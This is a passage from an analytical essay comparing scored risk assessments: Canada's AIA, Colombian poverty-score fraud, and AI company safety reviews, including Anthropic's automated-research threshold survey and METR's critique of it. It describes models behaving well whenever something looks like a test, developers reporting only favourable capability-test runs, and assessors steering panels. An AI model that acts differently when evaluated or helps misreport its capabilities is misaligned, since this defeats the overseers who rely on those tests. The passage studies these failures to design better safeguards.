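| The program is under intense public scrutiny | 3 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |
| Tally supports an officer instead of replacing one | 2 |
| The effects are reversible and brief | 2 |
| There is little to no impact in any of five areas, such as rights and health | 5 |
| Tally uses personal information | 4 |
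| It uses that information in decisions about the same people | 2 |
| The data is in the lowest "protected" class | 1 |
| The government controls the data, and the department collected all of it | 3 |
| The data comes from several sources | 4 |
| Tally connects to other computer systems | 4 |
| **Raw impact score** | **33** |

All the other answers score zero. Tally gets 33 of 126 points, or 26.2%, which puts it in Level 2. The department must find an expert reviewer and post a notice.

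If the team decides that public scrutiny is ordinary rather than intense, Tally's score drops to 30, or 23.8%. The same software is then in Level 1, which requires no reviewer and no notice.

The mitigation discount has the same effect. If the team earns 37 of the 46 mitigation points, Tally's score becomes 33 × 0.85 = 28.05, or 22.3%. Many of these points are for useful measures, such as a process to challenge decisions, a way for staff to override the system, and a log of changes to the model, which earn two points each.

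The discount matters more at higher levels. In the May 2026 version, a system with a raw score between 87 and 99 is in Level 3, but 62 mitigation points would move it to Level 2, where the department would no longer have to leave the final decision to a human. Good records and wide consultation could earn most of those points, although neither replaces a person who reviews each case.

The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for safeguards, since an unknown safeguard earns no points, but it can understate risks. If Tally's designers haven't yet decided whether to use several data sources, they enter 0 instead of 4, and Tally falls to Level 1. The second assessment should correct this, but by then the team has already planned its safeguards.

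### Two scores from the same analyst

Something close to Tally's change of level happened in practice. A senior economic analyst at the department that runs employment insurance completed two assessments of machine learning models that sort old claims needing recalculation. The models predict whether a recalculation would raise a person's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department can close the claims where it would not change. The two assessments may describe the same model.

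Employment and Social Development Canada's earlier *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave the system 27 points and placed it in Level 2. The later *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave it 30 points and placed it in Level 1.

A higher score led to a lower level because the questionnaire had grown, which made each old answer count for less. A score of 27 could be Level 2 only if the maximum was below 108, and by the later assessment the maximum was 126. Tally's 33 points would be under 20% of the 2026 maximum, and it would need 11 more points from the new questions to stay in Level 2.

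The analyst had also changed his answer about intense public scrutiny from yes to no. With a yes, the later score would have been 33, and the department would have needed a peer review and a notice. This does not show that he was trying to lower the score, since he also changed another answer to say that the system connects to other IT systems, which added four points. But he then claimed a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system, not connected to any other, and the two answers can't both be right.

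The later assessment also uses the same two sentences about reducing the backlog to answer six questions, including why the effect on people's rights would be small.

Neither assessment has a scored question about how often the model is wrong. The earlier one estimates that about 10% of recalculations change a benefit and that the model identifies unchanged claims with 90% accuracy. If the accuracy figure means that 90% of the claims the model labels "no change" really have none, the model is no better than closing claims at random. If it means that the model recognizes 90% of the unchanged claims, the model could be quite useful. People whose claims the department wrongly closes would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900.

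A peer reviewer might have asked which meaning was right. But the 2023 rules don't require peer review for Level 1 systems, so if a mistake puts a system in Level 1, no peer reviewer has to check it.

### How departments have used it

Departments were slow to comply at first. The Research Money article *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) counted 22 published assessments five years after the directive took effect, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

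Departments have published more assessments since then. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists an August 2025 assessment of facial recognition for passports, with a peer review.

In the third example, the immigration department (IRCC, 2023) gave one of its systems 52 points, which put it in Level 2, and 35 mitigation points. On the 126-point version of the questionnaire, 35 mitigation points was two short of the discount, but the discount would not have changed the system's level. All three scores mentioned here are in the two lowest levels, and three scores are too few to show how systems are distributed across the levels.

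Departments published some assessments late. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed the timing of publication among the problems, and the amended directive requires departments to publish before a system goes live. Benoit Deshaies, who helps run the process at the Secretariat, told Kaye that the assessments had improved but still varied in quality. IT departments did many of the early ones, and he doubted that technical staff alone could judge legal and social effects.

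The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and send the Secretariat a signed summary of compliance before launch. Level 1 systems would need a public notice, and peer reviewers would have to examine the assessment as well as the system. The review also proposed dropping the option of peer review through a journal, because a journal's reviewers were unlikely to cover the technical and ethical questions.

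The *Policy Summer Reading List* from IAB Canada, an advertising trade group, reported in 2025 that the government had updated the directive. The 2026 guidance mentions approval of assessments and a second reporting requirement, so at least those two proposals seem to have been adopted.

### Setting duties and predicting harm

Nobody appears to have checked AIA scores against harm that the systems later caused. Officials told Kaye that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets each question's points by judging how significant it is relative to the others. The directive requires departments to publish information on how well their systems work, but in late 2024 the Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page still listed the guidance for this as "upcoming".

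This gap would make a violence risk score unfit for its purpose, which is to predict violence. An AIA score is used to set precautions according to what is at stake, which doesn't require predicting whether harm will occur. Rules for dangerous cargo work similarly. A truckload of gasoline needs warning signs and a specially trained driver even though the trip will probably be uneventful.

A score that sets duties is badly designed if it puts heavy duties on harmless systems and light ones on harmful systems. Testing for this is difficult because the duties affect how much harm the systems cause. If human decision-makers catch most errors at Level 3, those systems could cause less harm than Level 1 systems even though the questionnaire ranked them correctly.

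Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing systems within one level, where the duties are the same. If the scores measure risk, systems with higher scores should have more complaints and more decisions overturned on appeal. Researchers could also compare systems just above and just below a cutoff, which have similar scores but different duties, to see whether the duties help. Both comparisons would need far more than 22 systems, as well as records of harm, which the fourth review's proposal to log complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides could provide.

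The capability thresholds in AI companies' policies also set duties, so companies can use them without outcome data too. But adding up points, as the AIA does, would suit them poorly. In the two employment insurance assessments, no answer earned more than four points, so no single answer could have raised a system to Level 2. In the later one, 18 of the 30 points came from questions about data and only nine from questions about impact. An AI model that could help a novice make a biological weapon should not get a low rating because it handles little personal data. Companies' thresholds avoid this problem because crossing any one of them is enough to trigger its duties.

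### What its defenders can claim

A 2018 paper, *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, argued that impact assessments lead to better-informed decisions, help institutions follow the law, and provide evidence of due diligence. A department that has to state whether people can challenge a decision may notice that they can't. A team can still answer with little thought, as the repeated paragraph in the employment insurance assessment shows, but the document is public, so outsiders can see this and complain.

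The questionnaire's best-supported benefit is the public record it creates. According to Kaye, the immigration department's assessments are the main public source on the automated systems that affect the clients of William Tao, an immigration lawyer and critic of the process. The department also published an analysis of one system's effects by gender and age, which helped lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the system categorized applicants. The OECD notes that the government used the assessments to help build its first public register of federal AI systems.

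Matching duties to the stakes also saves effort. A department doesn't need the Treasury Board's approval for a system that sorts dormant claims, but it might for one with irreversible effects. This works only if the questionnaire gives systems roughly the right impact levels. Fenwick McKelvey, a communications scholar quoted by Research Money, thought that the questionnaire's format might limit its power and that the score left room for interpretation.

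The questionnaire's most factual items leave the least room for judgment. Staff can look up whether a system uses personal data, but rating its effect on someone's dignity as "little to no impact" is an opinion. Murphy and Matthews point out that teams have an incentive to call risks manageable, since a higher rating can delay a project. They propose replacing these opinions with 64 observable factors, such as whether anyone has tested for bias.

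### A British toolkit without a total

The UK government offers its departments a more flexible method. The Central Digital and Data Office's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* has questions in nine categories, including fairness, security and financial risk. Many are open-ended, such as what fairness looks like where the department will use the system. The team lists the risks, scores each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiplies the two scores. It compares the results with the department's risk appetite, which the board approves in advance on a scale from "averse" to "eager". The team then avoids, reduces, transfers or accepts each risk.

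Suppose a British team assessed the employment insurance model. The model would almost certainly close some claims wrongly, so the likelihood is 5. The impact scale counts a cost to a citizen of under £1,000 as negligible, so the impact is 1, and the risk scores 5 out of 25. The score would be the same whether the model wrongly closed ten claims or 10,000. The toolkit lets the team adjust the weights, and the team could still treat this one risk as decisive.

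The British method doesn't tie duties to a total score or level, so a reviewer can respond to an unusual danger that would add little to the total on Canada's questionnaire. Two departments could also treat identical systems differently without either breaking a rule. It is unknown whether one country's method leads to safer systems than the other's.

Canadian teams can see how the questionnaire is scored, because in the Government of Canada's code for it, the label for each answer ends with the points it earns. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* website stores answers only on the user's own computer and lets people run the questionnaire as often as they like. A careful team can use this to find out which safeguards would help most, but a team that wants to be in Level 1 can just as easily try different answers until it gets there, and only the final version becomes public.

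## Colombia's poverty score: what happens when the formula is known

Nobody knows how often Canadian teams adjust their answers to reach a lower level, but a similar problem in Colombia is much better documented. The Colombian government began scoring families for poverty in the 1990s. Economists later used about 18 million of the records to work out when tampering began, where it was worst and roughly how many scores it changed.

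### A score with a line at 47

The scoring system, SISBEN, placed each family on a scale from 0 (poorest) to 100. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighborhoods and asked about housing, utilities, schooling, income and the people in the household. A computer program turned the answers to about 24 questions into a weighted average. In towns and cities, only families that scored 47 or less could get subsidized public health insurance.

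The national government wrote the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality chose when to interview people and processed the answers itself.

Camacho and Conover, in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010; final journal version 2011), studied the urban records from 1994 to 2003. They found no reliable jump at 47 in the first few years. Sometime after July 1997, the national planning department explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998 a sharp jump appeared exactly at 47, with many more people just below that score than just above it, and the jump grew through 2003.

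Before officials had the formula, local politicians seem to have used the interviews to win votes. Many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply around elections, especially before the 1997 mayoral elections. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt.

### Forged answers

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most matched the scores on record. This means the false scores came mostly from false answers that someone had entered, which the program then added up correctly. Officials had rarely changed the totals directly.

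Some of the forgers were careless. Four municipalities recorded whole-number scores that the formula cannot produce, all of them below 47. Another municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighborhoods but all had a score of 31, the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data entry clerk. In total, about 415,000 people had answers suspiciously like those of others in the same place and month. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of people in a 1993 national survey.

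Camacho and Conover found evidence against several innocent explanations for the step at 47. They counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that the formula does not naturally produce more scores just below 47. A recession in 1999 could have made more families poor, but the scores showed no step when they applied the formula to national household surveys from 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had nothing to gain. Better targeting of the poor is also an unlikely explanation, because the mix of neighborhoods officials visited hardly changed, and better targeting would have shifted the whole distribution downward without cutting it off at 47.

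The step was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral election had been close. In the six months before the next election, a one standard deviation increase in competitiveness was associated with a step about 0.18 standard deviations larger. Camacho and Conover found no such link in earlier months. The effect is modest, but its timing is hard to explain without politics. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another office later.

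By a rough calculation, about three million of Colombia's 40 million people had their scores changed, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified. This cost around 7% of the health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover concede that some of these people may have been truly in need, in which case the fraud made up for a flaw in the score.

Households also slanted their answers to qualify. Bottia, Cardona-Sosa and Medina (2012) estimate that close to a fifth of insurance beneficiaries were ineligible and got coverage by answering strategically, and that better-off households gained the most. They still judge the targeting in 1997 and 2003 acceptable, so a score can still send much of the money to the right families even when many people are gaming it.

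### How gaming works

The Colombian fraud needed five things, and a scored protocol in any field becomes vulnerable when they come together:

1. The government could not observe poverty directly, so it used a proxy, a set of facts that usually go with being poor. Someone could change the recorded facts without making anyone poorer.
2. The score had a cutoff. A few points mattered enormously near 47 and not at all near 80.
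3. Families below the cutoff got a valuable benefit, and politicians could trade it for votes.
4. Officials knew the formula, so they could tell which answers to change and by how much.
5. The same officials controlled the inputs.

Camacho and Conover put these incentives into a model of a mayor who chooses how many scores to lower:

$$p = \frac{\psi\,\phi\,R\,b\,(1-F)}{c}$$

Here $p$ is the share of people above the cutoff whose scores the mayor lowers, $R$ is what winning the election is worth to him, $b$ is what a lower score is worth to a voter, and $F$ is the share of people already below the cutoff. The Greek letters stand for how competitive the election is and how easily voters change sides. The cost of cheating, $c$, includes the risk of getting caught. Releasing the formula lowered $c$, and in this model halving $c$ doubles the cheating. Secrecy, audits and penalties all reduce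 cheating by raising $c$.

An AI company that reviews its own models meets all five conditions. Test scores are a proxy for danger, the company's policy sets a capability threshold, and a model that stays under it can go on sale sooner and with fewer safeguards. The company usually chooses the threshold and runs the tests itself.

### Gaming by the company

The best-documented example in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a popularity ranking now called Arena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a rating that is very influential in the industry.

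Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers had tested many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and could keep the weaker results private. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

This can raise a rating even if every published number is accurate. If 27 versions are equally good and luck typically moves a rating by 10 points, the highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average.

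Arena disputed the size of the effect. It calculated a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and said the gain fades as new votes come in. It also said every developer could test versions privately under a policy it had published in March 2024. The paper discloses that many of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena replied that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

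New votes remove the luck, but they don't help if a company tunes one version to please the site's voters and releases another. The Decoder reported that Meta had used a version of Llama 4 optimized for the benchmark, and that the model without this tuning scored much worse.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the score of a privately tested model stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted after its release. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. Nobody can stop a test of a public model once it has begun. But developers can still test several private versions and withdraw the ones they don't like. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result permanently and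 to cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time.

In a safety review, the company would usually want its model to score low on a test of dangerous abilities. Suppose it must add safeguards if the model scores 50 or more on a hacking test. The model's true level is 53, and luck typically moves a result by 4 points. The company could run the test five times and report only the lowest score without saying anything false. That score would be below 50 about 72% of the time, compared with about 23% for a single run.

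A developer could also choose to test a version of the model that looks safer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns against publishing results only for models with their safeguards on. Such a model looks less dangerous than it will be if users find a way around the safeguards.

Outsiders would seldom notice either practice. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 model-benchmark pairs and found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of them. Nearly all the results also lacked some of the information another team would need to repeat the test.

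### Gaming by the assessor

An assessor can choose the result first and then look for answers that produce it, as one of the security analysts did when scoring a minor flaw. Forensic experts leaned toward the side that paid them. A Canadian team just short of the 80% mark for safeguards has a reason to find one more to claim.

This can distort the scores even if nobody lies. A team whose model scores one point over the line will probably recheck its answers and find two or three that look too harsh, while a team whose model scores one point under has no reason to look for answers that were too generous. Each correction may be defensible, but because only scores over the line prompt a recheck, borderline models will tend to end up under it.

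A company could limit this by locking the first set of answers and requiring a written reason for each later change. An outside reader could then count how many changes went in the company's favor.

### Models that recognize a test

The model under review may also behave differently in a test than with real users. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best.

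It is less clear how much this changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' remarks that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior. Still, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model so often said that it was being tested.

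A model can distort a review by behaving well whenever something looks like a test. Unlike the Colombian fraud, this does not require knowledge of the formula or the cutoff, so hiding the scoring rule from the model would help very little.

### Defenses and what they cost

Colombia first tried keeping the formula secret. The second version of SISBEN, which began in 2003, also had new questions, and the government restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Early evidence from 2007, reported by Bottia and colleagues, suggested that the targeting had improved.

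The third version, in use from 2011, was easier to work out. *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), a report by Colombia's economic policy council, CONPES, found that municipalities could calculate a preliminary score before sending their data to the capital. Local teams and residents had learned from this which changes lowered a score. One type of housing made up no more than 7% of homes in national surveys but 24% to 43% of the answers in SISBEN, depending on the area. When one family reported moving from a house to a single room, with nothing else changed, its score fell from 12 to 5.1.

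Secrecy also has a drawback for honest people. In *Experimenting with Poverty*, a report for the Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma, Lopez (2020) describes asking the planning department how the fourth version predicts a family's income. The department refused to explain, saying disclosure could lead to fraud. Lopez objects that people cannot understand or challenge a secret score that decides whether they get help. The same objection applies to secret government tests of AI models.

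A regulator could publish the threshold and the abilities it covers while keeping the test questions secret and replacing them regularly. Each new set would have to be as hard as the last, or scores from different years would not be comparable. The regulator would also have to limit how often a company can take the test, because the company could learn from repeated attempts what the municipalities learned from preliminary scores.

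Checking answers against other records works even when everyone knows the formula. By August 2016 the planning department, DNP, had found 384,000 inconsistent cases by comparing SISBEN with health and pension data. In one, a family claimed to have no income although the father earned more than 6.4 million pesos a month. The department planned to check SISBEN's fourth version against at least 34 databases, including a credit-rating company's. Such checks intrude seriously on the lives of people who need help, and an inconsistency isn't always a lie. One flagged family still listed a woman who had died more than a year earlier, which may have been an oversight.

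An AI auditor could likewise compare a company's answers with its training logs and repeat some of its tests. The company would lose time and have to show outsiders valuable secrets.

An auditor doesn't need to repeat every test if the company can't predict which ones the auditor will repeat. Suppose a company has distorted three of its 40 tests. An auditor who repeats 10 at random has about a 59% chance of picking at least one of the three, and repeating 20 raises the chance to about 88%. Random checks work best against large-scale fraud. If Colombian inspectors had rechecked a random 2% of the people on file, they would have picked about 900 of the 45,000 with near-identical answers, but a single person who lied would have had a 98% chance of not being rechecked.

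Using several independent measures makes it harder to gain from one false answer. Eight variables made up half the score in SISBEN's third version, so changing one of them could shift the score substantially. If an AI review restricts a model whenever any of three separate tests flags it, a company or a model has to get past all three. But if each test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, and their errors are independent, the three together will flag about 27% of them.

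Penalties can make up for a low chance of getting caught. CONPES complained that the rules did not specify which acts of manipulation were crimes or how they were punished. The fourth version made people answer under oath and threatened to exclude them for false answers. According to Lopez, many people refused interviews because they feared that their score would change. The older data was already out of date, partly because families worried that they would lose their benefits if they reported a better life. By 2016, 74% of the people in the database had information that nobody had updated since 2009–2011.

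Penalties in AI reviews would work best for factual answers, such as whether the company tested the model it released, because it is hard to prove that a rating of "low risk" was a lie.

People in Colombia still want a lower score. In 2026, El Cronista's *Cómo actualizar el Sisbén en 2026* included a section on how to lower one's classification. According to the article, the classification changes only if the family's circumstances actually change, and the state checks what people report against its own records.

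### Gaming a panel

A company could avoid a known formula by letting a panel of experts decide. But the experts can judge only the evidence they see, and the company supplies most of it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively. It also discusses "safetywashing", the use of disclosures or metrics that create an appearance of safety but do little to make anyone safer. A long, careful report about risks a company has handled well can draw attention away from a risk it has barely studied.

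Choosing the panel's members may be even more effective. Suppose that of 20 qualified experts, 12 would favor releasing a model and eight would oppose it. A panel of five picked at random would have a majority against release about 30% of the time. An executive who knows the experts' views can reduce that chance to zero by choosing the panel, even though every member gives an honest opinion.

Steering an expert panel toward release is harder to detect than the Colombian fraud. Camacho and Conover could expose the forgers because the records contained every answer and date, and because anyone with the formula could recalculate the scores. If mayors had used their own judgment to decide who was poor, they could have favored their supporters without leaving a sharp break in the scores at the cutoff of 47. When a company has steered a panel, the only record is the minutes, and the reasons in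 them are sincere.

A scored AI review would not produce a visible pile-up, because a company releases only a few models a year, while Colombia had millions of scores. It would leave a list of answers that an auditor could check one at a time.

Panels can have safeguards too. An outside body could draw members at random from a list the company does not control, and members could have the right to demand evidence the company did not offer. A regulator could also give a second panel the raw test results without the company's report. If that panel were consistently more worried than the first, the regulator would have reason to suspect that the report, rather than the evidence, had persuaded the first panel.

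## Anthropic's automated-research threshold in 2026: a staff survey and an outside review

In February 2026, Anthropic based a finding about a risk from its newest model mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. Because the company had supplied the evidence and picked the judges, outsiders could test the finding only by examining both. METR reviewed the finding in the spring, and from August to October some of its staff worked inside Anthropic to measure the same risk more directly.

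### The threshold and its wording

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. One of the policy's thresholds concerns automated AI research. If models did most of a developer's research, each generation could help build the next one faster, and people might stop understanding what the systems were doing. The threshold is an early warning, so crossing it would not mean a catastrophe was near.

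In February 2026, a model crossed Anthropic's automated-research threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic called this a very high threshold. A model that could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks would not meet it, because the job also requires reliable work on long projects.

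Anthropic (2026) lists new versions of the policy that took effect on April 29, May 26 and July 8, and the July version was still current in December. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes its two ways of meeting the threshold. One is a model able to replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive price. The other is a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects such a doubling, under these conditions:

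- The comparison is with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automated research or engineering must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The February wording was based on a model's skill, while the second route in the July wording is based on the company's speed, which is easier to quantify. But that number depends on how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe, just as nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

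### When the tests stopped helping

Before February, Anthropic had set score levels on its research tests below which it could easily rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those levels, so the tests were saturated. Because the tests consisted mainly of short tasks, the scores didn't show that the model could replace a researcher.

The scores also depended on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. In one test, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one. Some of the surveyed staff thought Opus 4.6 might already meet the threshold with a powerful enough scaffold, and testers can't try every scaffold that somebody might build.

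Anthropic therefore relied on the survey and on its staff's impressions of how the model handled long, complex work. It said it might build longer tests but might also have to depend more on expert judgment, as it already did for biological risks. An internal team wrote up the evidence, a second team criticized the write-up, and Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results. Its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then made the decision.

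When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable model that met the standard for models above the threshold, so that its compliance would not rest on "difficult and subjective assessments". If the staff were wrong about Opus 4.6, Anthropic would at least have written the report.

### Sixteen colleagues

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its scaffold and tools, could replace an "L4", an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months. Eleven of the 16 respondents chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely". Anthropic messaged the other five directly and then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It said the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

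METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) drew on the survey questions and on Anthropic's summaries of the follow-ups. Its most serious objections concern the answer options and how much the survey can prove. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the published result would have been the same whether all 16 respondents put the chance at 1% or at 40%. Those answers can't support the conclusion in Anthropic's risk report that the risk of catastrophe was "very low".

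METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Suppose four of the 16 thought the model was close to the threshold, and one answer in eight was a slip in either direction. On average, five people would give a worrying answer, 1.5 of them by mistake. Following up with those five would correct the mistakes but miss the 0.5 people who were worried and ticked the wrong box, so the final count would be 3.5 instead of 4.

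That effect is too small to explain by itself how five worrying answers became none. Either each of the five had misread the question or changed their mind on their own, or the follow-up conversations persuaded some of them. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

One of the five never gave a direct answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR considered this inaccurate, because 15 people had put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one had not answered. METR included this objection in its original review but dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

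The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the safety level at stake, and its first line called the survey "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in" that level. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees could tell which answer the company expected.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument because, as METR pointed out, AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Progress could become dangerously fast if models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people still chose the direction. The July policy covers this case, since a doubling of speed is enough to meet the threshold.

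METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely for reasons outside the report. Its own tests had found the model incapable of such work, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

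METR's grading scale made it hard to see how serious the survey's flaws were. An issue counted as "critical" only if it made METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. METR already believed that conclusion for other reasons, so no flaw in the survey could count as critical. METR said it would otherwise probably have graded some of the flaws that way. Reviewers could avoid this problem by grading the company's evidence before considering anything else.

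### The survey beside other fields

The survey's faults are familiar from other fields, and most have cheap remedies.

| In the survey | In another field | A better design |
|---|---|---|
| Staff had different thresholds in mind | Security analysts split 60 to 40 on what one question meant | Rewrite the question and ask all 16 again |
| Some answers changed in conversation | After a chair's remark, three grant reviewers all raised their scores | Publish the first answers, and log each change with its reason |
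| All respondents worked for Anthropic | Forensic experts leaned toward the side that had hired them | Add raters from outside |
| The key question asked for the overall verdict | Army interviewers rated six traits first | Rate separate skills first, such as planning a month of work |
| Answers came in wide bands | Reef experts gave a lowest, a highest and a best estimate | Ask for percentages |

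METR recommended the last of these remedies, or at least an option such as "under 1%". It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model. More respondents would help least, since colleagues who use the same tools probably share many mistakes.

Anthropic could reuse the survey's three-month deadline, which made it possible to score each answer afterward. Asking the same question about ten models would start to show who forecasts well, which a single question about one model can't do.

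### What staff say about their own speed

METR distrusted the survey partly because of its own experiments. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an early-2025 trial in which software developers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed that it had made them faster. On average, they overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points. Today's models are far stronger, so the slowdown no longer applies, but the trial still shows how wrong people can be about their own speed.

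METR (2026) cited that result in May as a reason to doubt a new survey about the value of AI at work. METR's own staff reported the smallest benefit of any group surveyed, possibly because knowing about the earlier trial lowered their estimates.

Doubts about self-reports also came up before Opus 4.6. In the system card for Opus 4.5, heavy users reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of over three. Hjalmar Wijk of METR, quoted in *wunan's shortform*, suspected these numbers were too high. He also complained that the card provided very little evidence against an imminent and dramatic acceleration, because the research tests were close to saturated.

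If people tend to overrate AI's help, Anthropic's staff may also have overrated Opus 4.6, which would make their "unlikely" answers more reassuring. The survey's framing probably had the opposite effect. It is unclear which effect was larger, so METR's objection is that the answers were poorly calibrated rather than too low.

Randomized trials are becoming less useful too. They require people to do some tasks without AI, and in a later trial 30% to 50% of developers told METR (2026) that they were withholding tasks they did not want to do without it. The tasks where AI helps most were therefore missing from the trial, and METR considered its estimate a lower bound.

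Output is another possible measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and found a more than twofold gain in researchers' total output with every model he tried. His colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

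Even if he is right, that would not meet the threshold, because doubling researchers' output does not double the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the difference. She works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. A model's capability depends on both computing power and better algorithms. If algorithms supply a share $a$ of normal progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling total progress requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of

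$$s = \frac{1+a}{a}$$

This gives 3 if algorithms supply half of progress and 2.5 if they supply two-thirds, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' output has to rise by a factor of $s^2$. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses values of $s$ from 2 to 3, which gives a factor of four to nine. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that researchers now need a speed-up of roughly ten times.

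Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate of ten. The match is weak support because she considers her estimate very uncertain, and self-reports of this kind misled people in 2025.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August and covered the models it had on July 15. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

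METR read a private version of the same report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

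Anthropic's public statement may well have been true, but it gave the wrong impression, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. This kind of misreading is likely with a cutoff, because a reader who knows only which side a result fell on can't tell that it was close.

Anthropic was also fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

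Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, complained that the August report repeatedly conceded versions of his objections but left its conclusions unchanged. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

METR published its view as of July 15 on November 5, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that date was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic thought the models had probably not crossed it by then. So the two organizations roughly agreed about the probability but differed over how a report should describe a probability somewhat below one half.

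### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

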